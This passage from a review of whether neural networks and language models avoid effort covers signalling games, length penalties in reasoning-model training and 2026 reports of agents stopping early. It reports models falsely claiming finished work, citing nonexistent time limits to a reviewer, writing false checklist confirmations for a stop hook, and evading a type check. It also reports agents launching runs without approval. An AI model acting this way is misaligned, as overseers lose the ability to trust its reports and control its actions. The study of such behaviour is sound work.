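This happened even when the training included a bonus for more varied messages. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of coordinating two networks, since the listener has to learn to interpret every distinction the speaker makes. One of their conditions supports this explanation, because the messages were not economical when the speaker had no listener to coordinate with. In that condition, the listener already saw all eight digits, so the task required no information from the speaker, but the messages still carried a considerable amount. The listener was ignoring them, since shuffling them at random did not change its accuracy.

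The economy is real, but it saves no effort, because every message was one symbol long and took the same computation to produce, however much information it carried.

Edwards, Rohde and Conklin (2023), in *Anaphoric Structure Emerges Between Neural Networks*, looked for anaphora, a common form of economy in human speech. Anaphora is the use of an expression that refers back to something already mentioned, such as "she" in "Mary sits and she reads". One network in each pair, the speaker, had to convey sentences of the form "Mary walks and John smiles", some of which repeated the subject, the verb or both. Messages could have up to 10 characters from an alphabet of 26. Ten pairs trained with no penalty on length, and another ten trained with a penalty of 0.15 per character.

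The team reasoned that a language with pronouns should contain character sequences that occur only when something is repeated. Their measure of this, using two-character sequences, is zero for an invented language that spells everything out and about 0.27 for one with pronouns.

| Measure | No length cost | Length cost |
|---|---|---|
| Special two-character sequences | 0.148 | 0.210 |
| Special three-character sequences | 0.183 | 0.198 |
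| Mean length, nothing repeated | 9.92 | 9.63 |
| Mean length, subject and verb repeated | 9.92 | 9.35 |

The special sequences appeared without a penalty for length. Somewhat more appeared with one, although the margins of error for the two conditions overlap. Edwards and colleagues conclude that anaphoric structure can emerge "for free", but caution that their evidence is not definitive. They also expected the listener to be less certain about repeated words, as it would be with real pronouns, but the differences were not statistically significant.

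Without a cost for effort, the networks marked repetition in a special way, but a sentence that repeated both its subject and its verb took exactly as many characters as one that repeated nothing. Even with the cost, the extra shortening of repetitive sentences was too small to be statistically significant. English pronouns usually save the speaker some work, but these experiments show that a network can develop a similar-looking device for reasons unrelated to saving work.

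### Indifference

The 30-symbol messages don't by themselves show that the speakers prefer length, although Rita and colleagues write of an "innate preference" for long messages. Given two messages that work equally well, a thrifty speaker picks the shorter, a wasteful one picks the longer, and an indifferent one chooses without regard to length. An indifferent speaker can still produce long messages, because their length depends on whatever else affects the loss.

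The evidence suggests that these networks are indifferent to effort. Untrained speakers did not favour long messages. When Rita and colleagues changed only the listener's task, the average message length fell from about 30 symbols to about 20, although the speaker still had no penalty for length. Adding a penalty of at most 0.1 per symbol then reduced the average to 5.5. Speakers averse to effort should have shortened their messages once a code worked, because the padding no longer did anything, but the speakers without a penalty did not.

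A system that is indifferent to the length of its outputs can easily appear to prefer long or short ones. It will use thirty symbols where three would do if the extra ones help even slightly or only helped at an earlier stage. In another task, it could produce very short outputs. Output length is therefore poor evidence of a drive in either direction. To test for a drive, an experimenter has to change how length affects performance and see whether any preference remains.

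### From small networks to language models

In 2024, Galke and Raviv drew on these games to argue that language models have no innate pressure to reduce effort. They recommended that researchers who want to use language models to study how people learn language add such a pressure.

The games support the claim as it applies to networks in themselves. If two outputs earn the same loss, nothing in the loss favours the shorter one, whether the network is a large transformer or a small LSTM. But the direct evidence comes only from experiments with small networks as speakers, and Chaabouni and colleagues left transformers to later work. Ueda and Taniguchi note that most signalling-game studies after 2019 avoided messages of variable length, so few of them could have detected a tendency to shorten. *From Signals to Structure* (2026), in which two LLM agents play 200 rounds of a signalling game,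 also fixes the length of messages, so it can't show whether an LLM would shorten them unprompted.

We can infer much less from the games about a language model after training. The speakers in the games had never seen a human sentence, while a language model may have picked up human shortcuts from its training data even if nothing in its architecture favors saving effort. In Galke and Raviv's account, raters who preferred longer answers had much the same effect as the listener in the game. The model gets a better score for longer answers and no penalty for their length, so its answers grow.

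Galke and Raviv's remark that training does not usually include a length penalty describes what developers were doing in 2024. Experiments with small networks cannot show whether the remark is still true.

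## How objectives and data teach a model to think less

Galke and Raviv's remark no longer fits several reasoning models from 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes three levels of reasoning effort, each trained with its own length penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that rises in proportion to length. Both reports support Bengio's claim that developers train models to save computation. Developers can also shorten a model's reasoning without a length penalty, through the problems they choose, the limits they set or the texts the model imitates.

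### What a reward for correct answers permits

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. In the simplest scheme, a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer then gets the same reward after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 2,000.

A common algorithm for this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem it goes through four steps.

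1. The model writes a group of answers, often 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

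Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, use this last feature to explain why reasoning tends to get longer. Developers usually drop easy problems, because a model that always solves them learns nothing from them. The remaining problems need long solutions, so the model earns most of its rewards with long answers. Bounhar and colleagues also argue formally that, on average, each further token leaves the final answer at least as predictable as before, even if the token is meaningless, so padding is an easy way to reduce uncertainty. However, a more predictable answer is not necessarily correct, and only correct answers earn a reward, so the argument doesn't show that padding increases reward.

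Reasoning can also get shorter under such a reward. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model this way, its average output on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, shrank from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, while accuracy stayed at 88.8%. They had cut off reasoning at 8,192 tokens during training, which may explain some of the change. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model that answered questions about sound ended up writing almost no reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), the model's reasoning collapsed after about 70 training steps and it began guessing.

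Reasoning may not have helped much on the tasks in the last two cases, which could explain why the models did less of it although nobody asked them to. If a quick guess is correct about as often, the reward does nothing to preserve the reasoning, and even a slight pressure towards short outputs, such as a length bias hidden in the loss, can gradually remove it. This would be the same indifference to length that the signalling networks showed, except that the pressure there was towards longer outputs.

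### A price on every token

A length penalty removes this indifference. In its simplest form the reward is

R = c − λn

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length in thousands of tokens, and λ is the price per thousand. If a model is correct with probability p at a given length, its expected reward there is p − λn.

Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 90% with 8,000 and 92% with 20,000. The last three columns of the table show its expected reward under three different penalties on token use.

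| Tokens | Accuracy | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 20,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

With no penalty, the best length is 20,000 tokens. A penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens reduces it to 8,000, because the last 12,000 tokens add only 0.02 to the accuracy and subtract 0.12 from the score. A penalty of 0.02 reduces it to 2,000, because going from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens adds 0.10 to the accuracy and again subtracts 0.12. The model is equally capable in all three cases. Even a penalty of 0.002, which subtracts only 0.04 from the score of a 20,000-token answer, makes 8,000 tokens the better choice.

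The theory of the expected value of control describes this trade-off in people, but here a developer chooses the penalty for effort and writes it down.

The idea is older than reasoning models. Alex Graves introduced it in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time, and Graves let the network repeat its computation on an item before moving to the next. After each pass the network produced a halting probability, and it stopped when these probabilities added up to about 1. Training lowered

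L = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

where the ponder cost rises with the number of passes and τ is its price. Without this term, nothing would have discouraged the network from using every pass available. The results depended heavily on the choice of τ, as *PonderNet* (2021) notes. The ponder cost could also jump suddenly when a halting probability changed slightly, according to *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017). In a reasoning model, tokens take the place of passes and λ takes the place of τ.

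### Who pays, and how much

Many developers penalize length only in correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a version in which a correct answer earns 1 − λn and a wrong one earns 0. For the invented model in the table, this rule gives the same best length at each of the three values of λ.

A flat price has the drawback that a thousand tokens cost the same on a hard problem, which may need them, as on an easy one. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, instead give a correct answer the reward

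R = 1 + α / length^γ

and a wrong answer nothing. With their example values of α = 4 and γ = 0.5, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns 1.231 and one of 600 tokens earns 1.163, a difference of 0.068. Between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.008. The pressure to be brief is therefore strong on problems that the model can solve in a few lines and almost absent on those that take pages.

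They trained a model with 7 billion weights on primary-school word problems from the GSM8K collection, then also tested it on harder material.

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 1,629 | 218 | 92.6% | 90.1% |
| MATH-500 | 4,141 | 1,906 | 92.4% | 91.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 12,816 | 9,056 | 54.7% | 55.7% |

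Although the model had trained only on school problems, it saved tokens on competition problems too, in tests that did not penalize length. A length penalty during training can thus create a lasting disposition to be brief that extends beyond the training problems. Within mathematics at least, this comes close to a drive to save effort, though the drive clearly came from the penalty.

Agents need a slightly different scheme because they also spend tokens on tool commands. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives each successful run a free allowance of N tokens and then charges by the logarithm:

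R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

Here n is the number of tokens the agent wrote, including its reasoning and commands but not the results its tools returned. Each doubling of n beyond the allowance adds the same penalty, about 0.69α. Failed runs receive no penalty for length, so the agent can explore a difficult task without accumulating one.

### When the penalty ruins the model

A long wrong answer wastes more computation than a short one, but Lee and colleagues found that penalizing length in wrong answers as well as correct ones can destroy a model's ability to reason. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with several reward formulas and kept the other conditions the same. In the table, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. The results are for MATH-500 after 1,200 training steps, except for the run without a length term, whose results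 are from step 1,000, its best point.

| Reward | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| c (no length term) | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| c + 0.3c(1 − ℓ/L), first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| c + 0.3c(1 − ℓ/L), second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| c − 0.3ℓ/L (wrong answers pay too) | 68.0% | 561 |

The model in the last row was still doing well at step 400, with 86.8% accuracy at 3,279 tokens. By the end of training, it solved none of the problems from the 2025 AIME competition, down from 30% before training.

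The damage comes from the way GRPO compares answers. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers to a problem, one 4,000 tokens long and the other 4,100. With the last reward in the table, they get about −0.146 and −0.150. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the size of this gap doesn't matter, and the shorter answer gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1. If length did not count, a correct answer paired with a wrong one would also get +1. GRPO therefore reinforces saving 100 tokens on a wrong answer as strongly as getting the answer right.

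Groups in which all 16 answers are wrong are uncommon. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will produce one in about 2.8% of groups. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty still steadily pushes the model to shorten wrong answers, but less strongly. As the reasoning gets shorter, more answers are wrong, so length decides the outcome in more groups.

Lee and colleagues say the advantage grows without limit as the lengths in a group become nearly equal. But their formula for a pair of answers gives 1 for any difference in length, however small, so the problem is better described as an advantage that doesn't shrink as the difference does. They also report collapses with a wrong-answer term as small as 0.01, but the formula they print for those runs would reward longer wrong answers, so the runs are hard to interpret.

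One of the two runs that gave a brevity bonus only to correct answers also collapsed, so exempting wrong answers does not always prevent collapse. The same mechanism can explain this, because when all 16 answers are correct, their rewards again differ only because of length. All of these results come from one small model and very few runs.

Other evidence suggests that the length penalty does harm only in combination with particular features of the training. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes training that applies the full length penalty to wrong answers, but only once they come close to the maximum length. Two wrong answers of moderate length therefore get the same reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, traced similar accuracy losses partly to the way GRPO rescales rewards within each group. When they rescaled over the whole batch of problems instead, the outputs still became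 shorter but accuracy recovered.

The objective does not reward the collapse. On the MATH-500 figures, the model with the penalty on all answers would have earned an average reward of roughly 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end, so its reward fell as it came to reason far less. The training algorithm caused the collapse, though someone who saw only the model's outputs might call it lazy.

### Economy without a price

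Developers usually leave easy problems out of training, but Bounhar and colleagues included some. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on a mix that favoured moderately easy problems, leaving out only those the model already solved on every attempt. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no term for length. In a second, shorter stage, they moved on to harder problems.

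Across six tests, mean output fell from 11,491 tokens to 5,712. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 73.3% to 70.0%, a difference of one problem in thirty. Bounhar and colleagues attribute the savings to the easy problems, which supply most of the rewards and have short solutions, so training makes the model more likely to write short solutions.

But the training also cut off every output at 16,000 tokens. At the start, more than 15% of answers hit this limit, and truncated answers received no reward. The limit may account for much of the saving, because the trained model was compared with the original model, not with one trained under the same limit on hard problems alone. Either way, the model learned to write shorter answers without a per-token penalty.

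The simplest length penalty is a hard limit. Liu and colleagues gave no reward to answers longer than a set maximum, such as 4,000 tokens, and with their improved training method they cut the mean length by over 70% without losing accuracy. Some developers tighten the limit as training goes on, as in ThinkPrune, a method mentioned in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026).

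In one of Liu's less successful runs, the model seemed to save effort for its own sake. Its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although answers up to 4,000 tokens carried no length penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to easy problems, which had come to make up a large part of each batch and needed only short answers. When they removed the problems that the model always solved or always failed, the answers first shortened and then grew again to use the permitted length. Their explanation is incomplete, since a group of answers that all earn the same reward should teach the model little. Still, the unneeded brevity went away when the data changed, which is good evidence that the data caused it.

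A token limit can also discourage long reasoning by making problems compete for the same tokens. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), the model has to solve three problems within a total of 5,120 tokens. There is no penalty per token, but a long answer to the first problem may leave no room for the third. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) treats this as an opportunity cost, meaning that extra reasoning on one problem does harm only if it prevents a correct answer to another. Kurzban and colleagues gave much the same account of why thinking is effortful for people. However, *R³-Bench* (2026), which gives models a contest of several problems with one token budget, reports that they struggle to use the budget well.

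Finally, a model can learn brevity by imitating human text, since textbooks leave steps to the reader and people often post an answer online without the working. Developers can strengthen this effect by training a model on shortened reasoning. In one method, developers deleted the less important words from the examples, and the trained models often left out conjunctions in their own answers. Brevity learned this way is closer to a narrow habit than to a drive because, according to Ling and colleagues, the training works well on problems like those in the examples but carries over poorly to others.

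### What effort settings change

Many reasoning models let the user choose a level of effort, and developers create these levels in different ways. *DeepSeek-V4* uses separate penalties, while its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses an exponential token penalty. Beam's developers combine their penalty with a number that specifies how much effort the model should use. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which surveys such methods, notes that developers instead enforce a budget for Qwen3 by interrupting its reasoning while the model is in use.

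Sun and colleagues tested eight models on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software repairs. Each model solved some tasks at every effort setting. Low effort was enough for these, so a model that saved effort where possible should have cost about the same at every setting. Instead, the cost of these tasks rose with the setting, and in the most extreme case the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of $0.27 per task at its low setting and $1.24 at its highest reported setting, and the average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

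Some of the extra effort went into checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. The extra checks weren't necessarily wasted, because the researchers found out only afterwards that the low-effort attempts had succeeded, and a model doesn't have that information in the middle of a task.

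Turning reasoning off did not reliably save effort either. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. A model that thinks less at each step may need many more steps, so its total effort can be large even when it uses few reasoning tokens.

Hu and Wang (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, after testing two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six kinds of reasoning problem at three effort levels. The effort level made almost no difference to the number of reasoning tokens on arithmetic. It made some difference on other tasks, but far less than the type of task did. The models used more tokens on harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two, than on easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. Average token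 counts for the six tasks also correlated with the time people needed for them, at about 0.89 for every effort level.

Hu and Wang infer that the setting acts as a ceiling, and that training has already fixed how a model divides its effort among problems. The evidence is suggestive at best. They tested only two closely related models, and their statistical tests of whether the setting affects the match with human times were inconclusive. They also did not show directly that outputs stop at a ceiling.

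Sun and colleagues describe the effort setting as closer to a fixed multiplier, and reject the idea that it is a ceiling. The two accounts imply different token counts for easy problems. Suppose a sum takes 100 tokens and a proof takes 10,000 at low effort. If high effort triples token use, the sum will take 300 tokens and the proof 30,000. If high effort only raises a ceiling from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, the sum will still take 100, while the proof can take up to 30,000.

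Both accounts may be right about the models they describe. Hu and Wang counted tokens in single answers to short problems, where there may be little left to do after the calculation is finished. Much of Sun's evidence comes from agents, which can always run another check, and each extra step adds computation because the agent has to process the history of its work again. The models also came from different developers, who trained the models' effort levels in different ways.

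Neither study shows that these models have their own drive to save effort. A model with a strong aversion to effort should use little computation on tasks that need little, whatever the effort setting. The models in Sun's experiments did not, although a high setting is itself a request for more work and could override a weak aversion. The models in Hu and Wang's study did use little computation on easy sums at every level. But a model can match effort to difficulty without an aversion to effort. The small transformers of Moosa and colleagues gave harder tokens more passes without any penalty per pass. Where developers have published how they made a low setting use less computation, the reduction comes from a penalty or a limit that they supplied.

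## Early stopping and avoidance of tedious work in current models

In 2026, users and researchers reported much behaviour that looks like effort aversion. Almost all of it has at least one other explanation, and some reports describe models that work too much. Outsiders cannot see the rewards used to train most commercial models, so they have to infer the causes from behaviour.

### A drive to stop early

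Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the most detailed account of early stopping. He bases it mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on large projects where agents ran for a long time without supervision. On big, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left out part of the work and then reported that it had finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked it to change how a program ran so that a user could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed.

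The model usually skipped the parts that were harder or that it was more likely to get wrong. When Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied straight away that it had not, so it could recognise that its work was incomplete, at least when asked.

Greenblatt tried several remedies for early stopping. He instructed the agent to be thorough and to resist its bias towards stopping, but it often stopped anyway. He added a checklist and a second AI to review the work, and the agent answered the reviewer's objections by citing time constraints that did not exist. He then used a stop hook, a script that runs when an agent tries to finish, to keep the agent from exiting until it wrote a sentence confirming that the checklist was complete. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. When he gave the agent a budget, it cited the budget as a reason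 to stop.

This resistance to instructions is his account's best evidence for a drive. A model that had only misjudged how much work he wanted should have done more once he told it to. But he doesn't say how often this happened, and he acknowledges that his tasks are unusually large and hard to check. Other people told him that such problems were less severe in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Several features of training could produce early stopping. Greenblatt suggests that one is a length penalty. If the training tasks were shorter than his projects, the stopping point that earned the most reward in training would come too soon on his projects. He also suspects that training on work that is hard to check rewarded models for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious. In that case, the model skips work to avoid visible failure, and any saving of effort is incidental.

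Another possible cause is the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and often finished just before filling it. In training, a run that overflowed the window may have failed, which would teach a model to finish before reaching the limit. Opus 4.6 has a window of 1 million tokens and tended to stop after about 500,000 to 700,000. The larger window came with a later stopping point, as this explanation predicts, but Opus 4.6 still had about 300,000 to 500,000 tokens left when it stopped.

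Early stopping might result from random error rather than a disposition to stop. An agent on a long task has many chances to decide that it is done, and one wrong decision to stop ends the run, whereas wrongly continuing only wastes a few steps. If an agent has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping at each of 50 such points, it will stop early in about 64% of runs. Random error would explain why early stopping is most common on large tasks, but not why strict instructions to continue made so little difference.

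The training against endless loops described earlier may also explain early stopping. When several agents share notes, one may write that the project is complete, and later agents may accept this despite evidence to the contrary. This resembles the imagined agent with its notes, but these agents pass on a false belief about one project, which would disappear if the notes were removed.

Greenblatt interprets the models as seeking apparent success. He thinks training left them with a collection of habits that made work look good to a grader, and he doubts that they are deliberately pursuing a goal of their own. He sees about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and is more confident of this for early stopping than for exaggerated claims of success.

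### Models that keep going

Other users had the opposite problem. In an online discussion started by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, one user described asking the agent to delete a test that kept failing. A few minutes later, the agent was still trying to fix the test because it had decided that would be better than deleting it.

A developer of weather-forecasting models had similar experiences with Opus 4.6. The developer asked for help running a model and mentioned that it would run on another machine, but the agent prepared to launch it immediately. On another occasion, the agent proposed a series of runs and asked for approval. The developer replied only "bye for now I'm busy", and the agent went ahead. The developer admits that both messages were somewhat ambiguous. In less ambiguous experiments with Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code, some agents kept optimising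 a program after learning that the job was closed and needed no more work.

Opus 4.6 could also think for too long. Anthropic received complaints that it sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the Claude Code interface seemed to have frozen.

A general aversion to effort would make a model do less in all of these situations, but the reports fit better with narrower habits that training instilled for different circumstances. For example, a developer whose early agents gave up too easily might have trained later ones to persist, while a length penalty or a fear-like avoidance of long contexts might have made the same agents end big projects early. Greenblatt's interpretation can also explain many of these cases, since a repaired test looks more like success than a deleted one. But these are a handful of anecdotes, and nobody has measured how often one model does too little and how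 often too much on the same set of tasks.

### The Claude Code complaints

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 rest on much more data. Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of her team's use of the tool. According to TechRadar, it covered more than 6,800 sessions, nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning. In early March, a stop hook had caught no cases of the agent giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. Later it caught about ten a day. Laurenzo concluded that the agent had become lazy and, Nolan reports, tended to choose the easiest or fastest action over the best one.

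Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that many users suspected Anthropic had weakened the model to save money or to free computing power for other models. Anthropic acknowledged changing the default level of reasoning but denied doing so because of a shortage of computing power.

On 23 April, Anthropic gave the dates of the three product changes that it blamed.

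| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less thinking, faster replies |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The bug shows how a fault outside the model can look like carelessness. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software instead cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

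The brevity instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 words in its final reply. Nolan mentions this instruction as a cause of the laziness, but it can't explain Laurenzo's audit, because Axios was already quoting her complaint on 16 April, the day the instruction took effect.

Anthropic's three changes also don't explain the timing of the decline in the audit. Laurenzo dated it to February and estimated that the depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by the end of that month. Cherny replied with two explanations. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users, so the transcripts stored on their computers no longer contained it, and an audit of those transcripts could count hidden reasoning as missing. Opus 4.6 had also arrived on 9 February with adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how long to think.

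The second explanation leaves more room for a disposition in the model itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) stresses that the three later changes did not alter the model's weights. In February, however, a new model replaced the old one, and it could decide how long to reason. If it really thought less, the model made that choice, although its training had shaped how it chose.

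### A choice between less work and more

A model that stops early is usually breaking an instruction, so it is hard to tell whether it is averse to the work or has failed to understand or obey. An experiment can avoid this problem by letting the model choose between two amounts of work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models from 10 providers this way, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

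Each trial offered two versions of the same task, one with n items and the other with 2n. The model wrote its choice on the first line and then had to do that version. The three tedious tasks were converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, inventing funny expansions of acronyms and composing one-sentence metaphors. For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. For metaphors, which take more words, they ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model did 900 trials.

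Since a metaphor is longer than a Roman numeral, Wang and colleagues compared the tasks by the number of tokens they took and not by the number of items. For each model and task they fitted the curve

P(chose shorter) = σ(a + b × log₂ T)

where T is the average number of tokens in the shorter version, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's choices. They then averaged the curve over the range of lengths typical of that model. Subtracting the creative average from the tedious one gives the gap Δ. If a model took the shorter version 80% of the time in tedious tasks and 50% of the time in creative ones, for example, Δ would be 0.30.

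The models usually took the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference (Δ) tended to be larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, Δ correlated with a general index of capability at 0.83. Among the nine that answer without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The other two models reason only when they judge it necessary, so they belong to neither group. The more capable reasoning models took the shorter version more often for tedious tasks and less often for creative ones. In the models that don't reason, most of the change with capability was in the tedious tasks.

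Wang and colleagues call this pattern tedium aversion. They argue that a drive to save tokens can't explain it, because a model with only that drive would take the shorter version as readily whether the tokens went into metaphors or Roman numerals. More capable models also used tools more often in sessions where they were free to do as they liked for up to ten turns with a web browser and a command line. The correlation between capability and number of tool uses was 0.65.

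Tedium aversion differs from effort aversion. A given model uses roughly the same computation for two outputs of the same length, so a preference that depends on the kind of task is about something other than computation. The models also had strong preferences between tasks in the study's other experiments. For instance, they favoured professional and technical work over work in real estate, and explaining a concept over recommending a product.

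#### Whether the preference is emergent

Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. AI companies train models to be helpful assistants and want to sell models that do tedious work, so an aversion to tedium runs against the companies' commercial interests.

But a company can train a model to have a preference that the company doesn't want. Tedious tasks like these have right answers that a program can check, and the length penalties that developers publish usually apply to such tasks. Creative writing needs a human or a second model as judge, and human judges have tended to favour longer answers. A model that had learned to write briefly when a program checks its answers and at length when a person judges them would have a positive gap, but it would still be saving tokens, only on one kind of task.

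The models might also be avoiding mistakes. A model that converts each number correctly 99% of the time will get all 80 conversions right in about 45% of attempts, but all 160 in only 20%. If its training rewarded only fully correct answers, the shorter list is the better choice. A list of metaphors has no wrong answers in the same sense, so the model has less reason to keep it short. Kool and colleagues had to rule out the avoidance of mistakes before they could attribute people's choices to an aversion to effort, and the experiment with n and 2n items does not rule it out in models.

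The preference may also come from human writing, since people often complain about sorting and copying but seldom about thinking up metaphors. Comparing each finished model with its base model, the version after pre-training and before post-training, would help test this. Wang and colleagues had no access to base models, so they acknowledge that they can't say which preferences come from pre-training or which post-training choices produced the rest. Their evidence shows that probably nobody wanted the models to be averse to tedium, but it doesn't rule out that some feature of training selected for this aversion.

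They measure effort by counting both reasoning and answer tokens, but note that it might involve more than the number of tokens, as it does in people. To write a sorted list of 80 words, the model has to keep track of the words it has already used, while each metaphor doesn't depend on the others. If that makes long lists harder in a way that a token count doesn't measure, part of the apparent tedium aversion may be an aversion to difficulty.

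Position bias is another reason for caution about the link with capability. In the study's other experiments, many models, especially those that do not reason before choosing, often favoured an option because it came first or second. The order of the options was random, so a model that chose entirely by position would take the shorter version half the time in every task, and its gap would be zero. Part of the rise in Δ might therefore occur because better models respond more to what the options contain, not because they are more averse to tedium.

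Anthropic has also studied its models' choices between tasks. Wang and colleagues note that its system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover preferences about the difficulty of tasks, along with four other features such as helpfulness and urgency. Those tests involve only Claude models, and a preference about difficulty is not the same as one about length, because a hard problem can have a short solution.

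### Giving up when the errors are many

Another experiment varied how much work a task seemed to need and counted how often an agent gave up. The agent, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, is an open coding model that does not reason before it acts. It had to add a small file to a software package, set up an automatic check that blocks any change while the package contains type errors, and then save its change. A type error is a place where a program may be using the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number. The package already had 10, 51 or 258 of these errors, and the instructions told the agent to fix any that came up. The experimenters ran the task 100 times at each level.

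| Type errors | Runs in which the agent quit | Quits with no edits | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 of 100 | 1 of 58 (2%) | 56 |
| 51 | 64 of 100 | 50 of 64 (78%) | 20 |
| 258 | 76 of 100 | 71 of 76 (93%) | 17 |

The rise from 58 to 76 understates the change. With 10 errors, the agent nearly always tried to repair something before it quit, but with 258 it hardly ever did. In one run with 258 errors, it took 12 steps and then reported that the check was working correctly because the check had blocked the change. This is unlikely to be an honest misreading of the task, since the agent should then have misread it just as often when there were only 10 errors.

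The agent could also get its change through by evading the check. It did this in 25, 33 and 22 of the 100 runs, so cheating did not clearly become more common as the work grew. Honest repairs did become rarer, falling from 15 runs at the lowest level to none at the other two.

The experimenters think that the agent reacted reflexively to the number of errors. It ran the type checker and received the full list of errors, but never worked out how long the repairs would take. The number was a good estimate of the work, since each error took about one changed line to fix, but the agent didn't check this.

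A second test complicates this reading. The experimenters kept the 258 errors and added a short paragraph about grading. In one version, a complete solution would earn full credit and anything less would earn none, while in the other, credit would be proportional to the number of errors fixed. The agent began repairs and verified them with the type checker in 1 of 100 runs under the all-or-nothing version and in 41 under the proportional one. Evasions of the check stayed at 12 under both. The agent never received a grade, so the difference came from the wording alone.

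If the agent had been reacting only to the number 258, it should have behaved the same way in both versions. The theory of the expected value of control fits the results better. Each run was limited to 100 steps, too few to repair all 258 errors, so under all-or-nothing grading effort could not raise the agent's score, just as the proofreader's effort could not change her chance of success. With partial credit, each repair raised the score. The agent need not have calculated any of this, since training on many graded tasks could have taught it to respond to such cues.

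The paragraph may also have worked as an instruction. The original task was mainly to add a file and save a change, with repairs mentioned at the end. If the score is the share of errors fixed, the agent can infer that fixing errors is the main job. One could separate the two explanations by giving repairs the same emphasis without mentioning a grade. Under either explanation, the agent did not have a fixed unwillingness to do long repairs, because adding a few words much reduced its refusal to begin.

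### Beliefs about the grader

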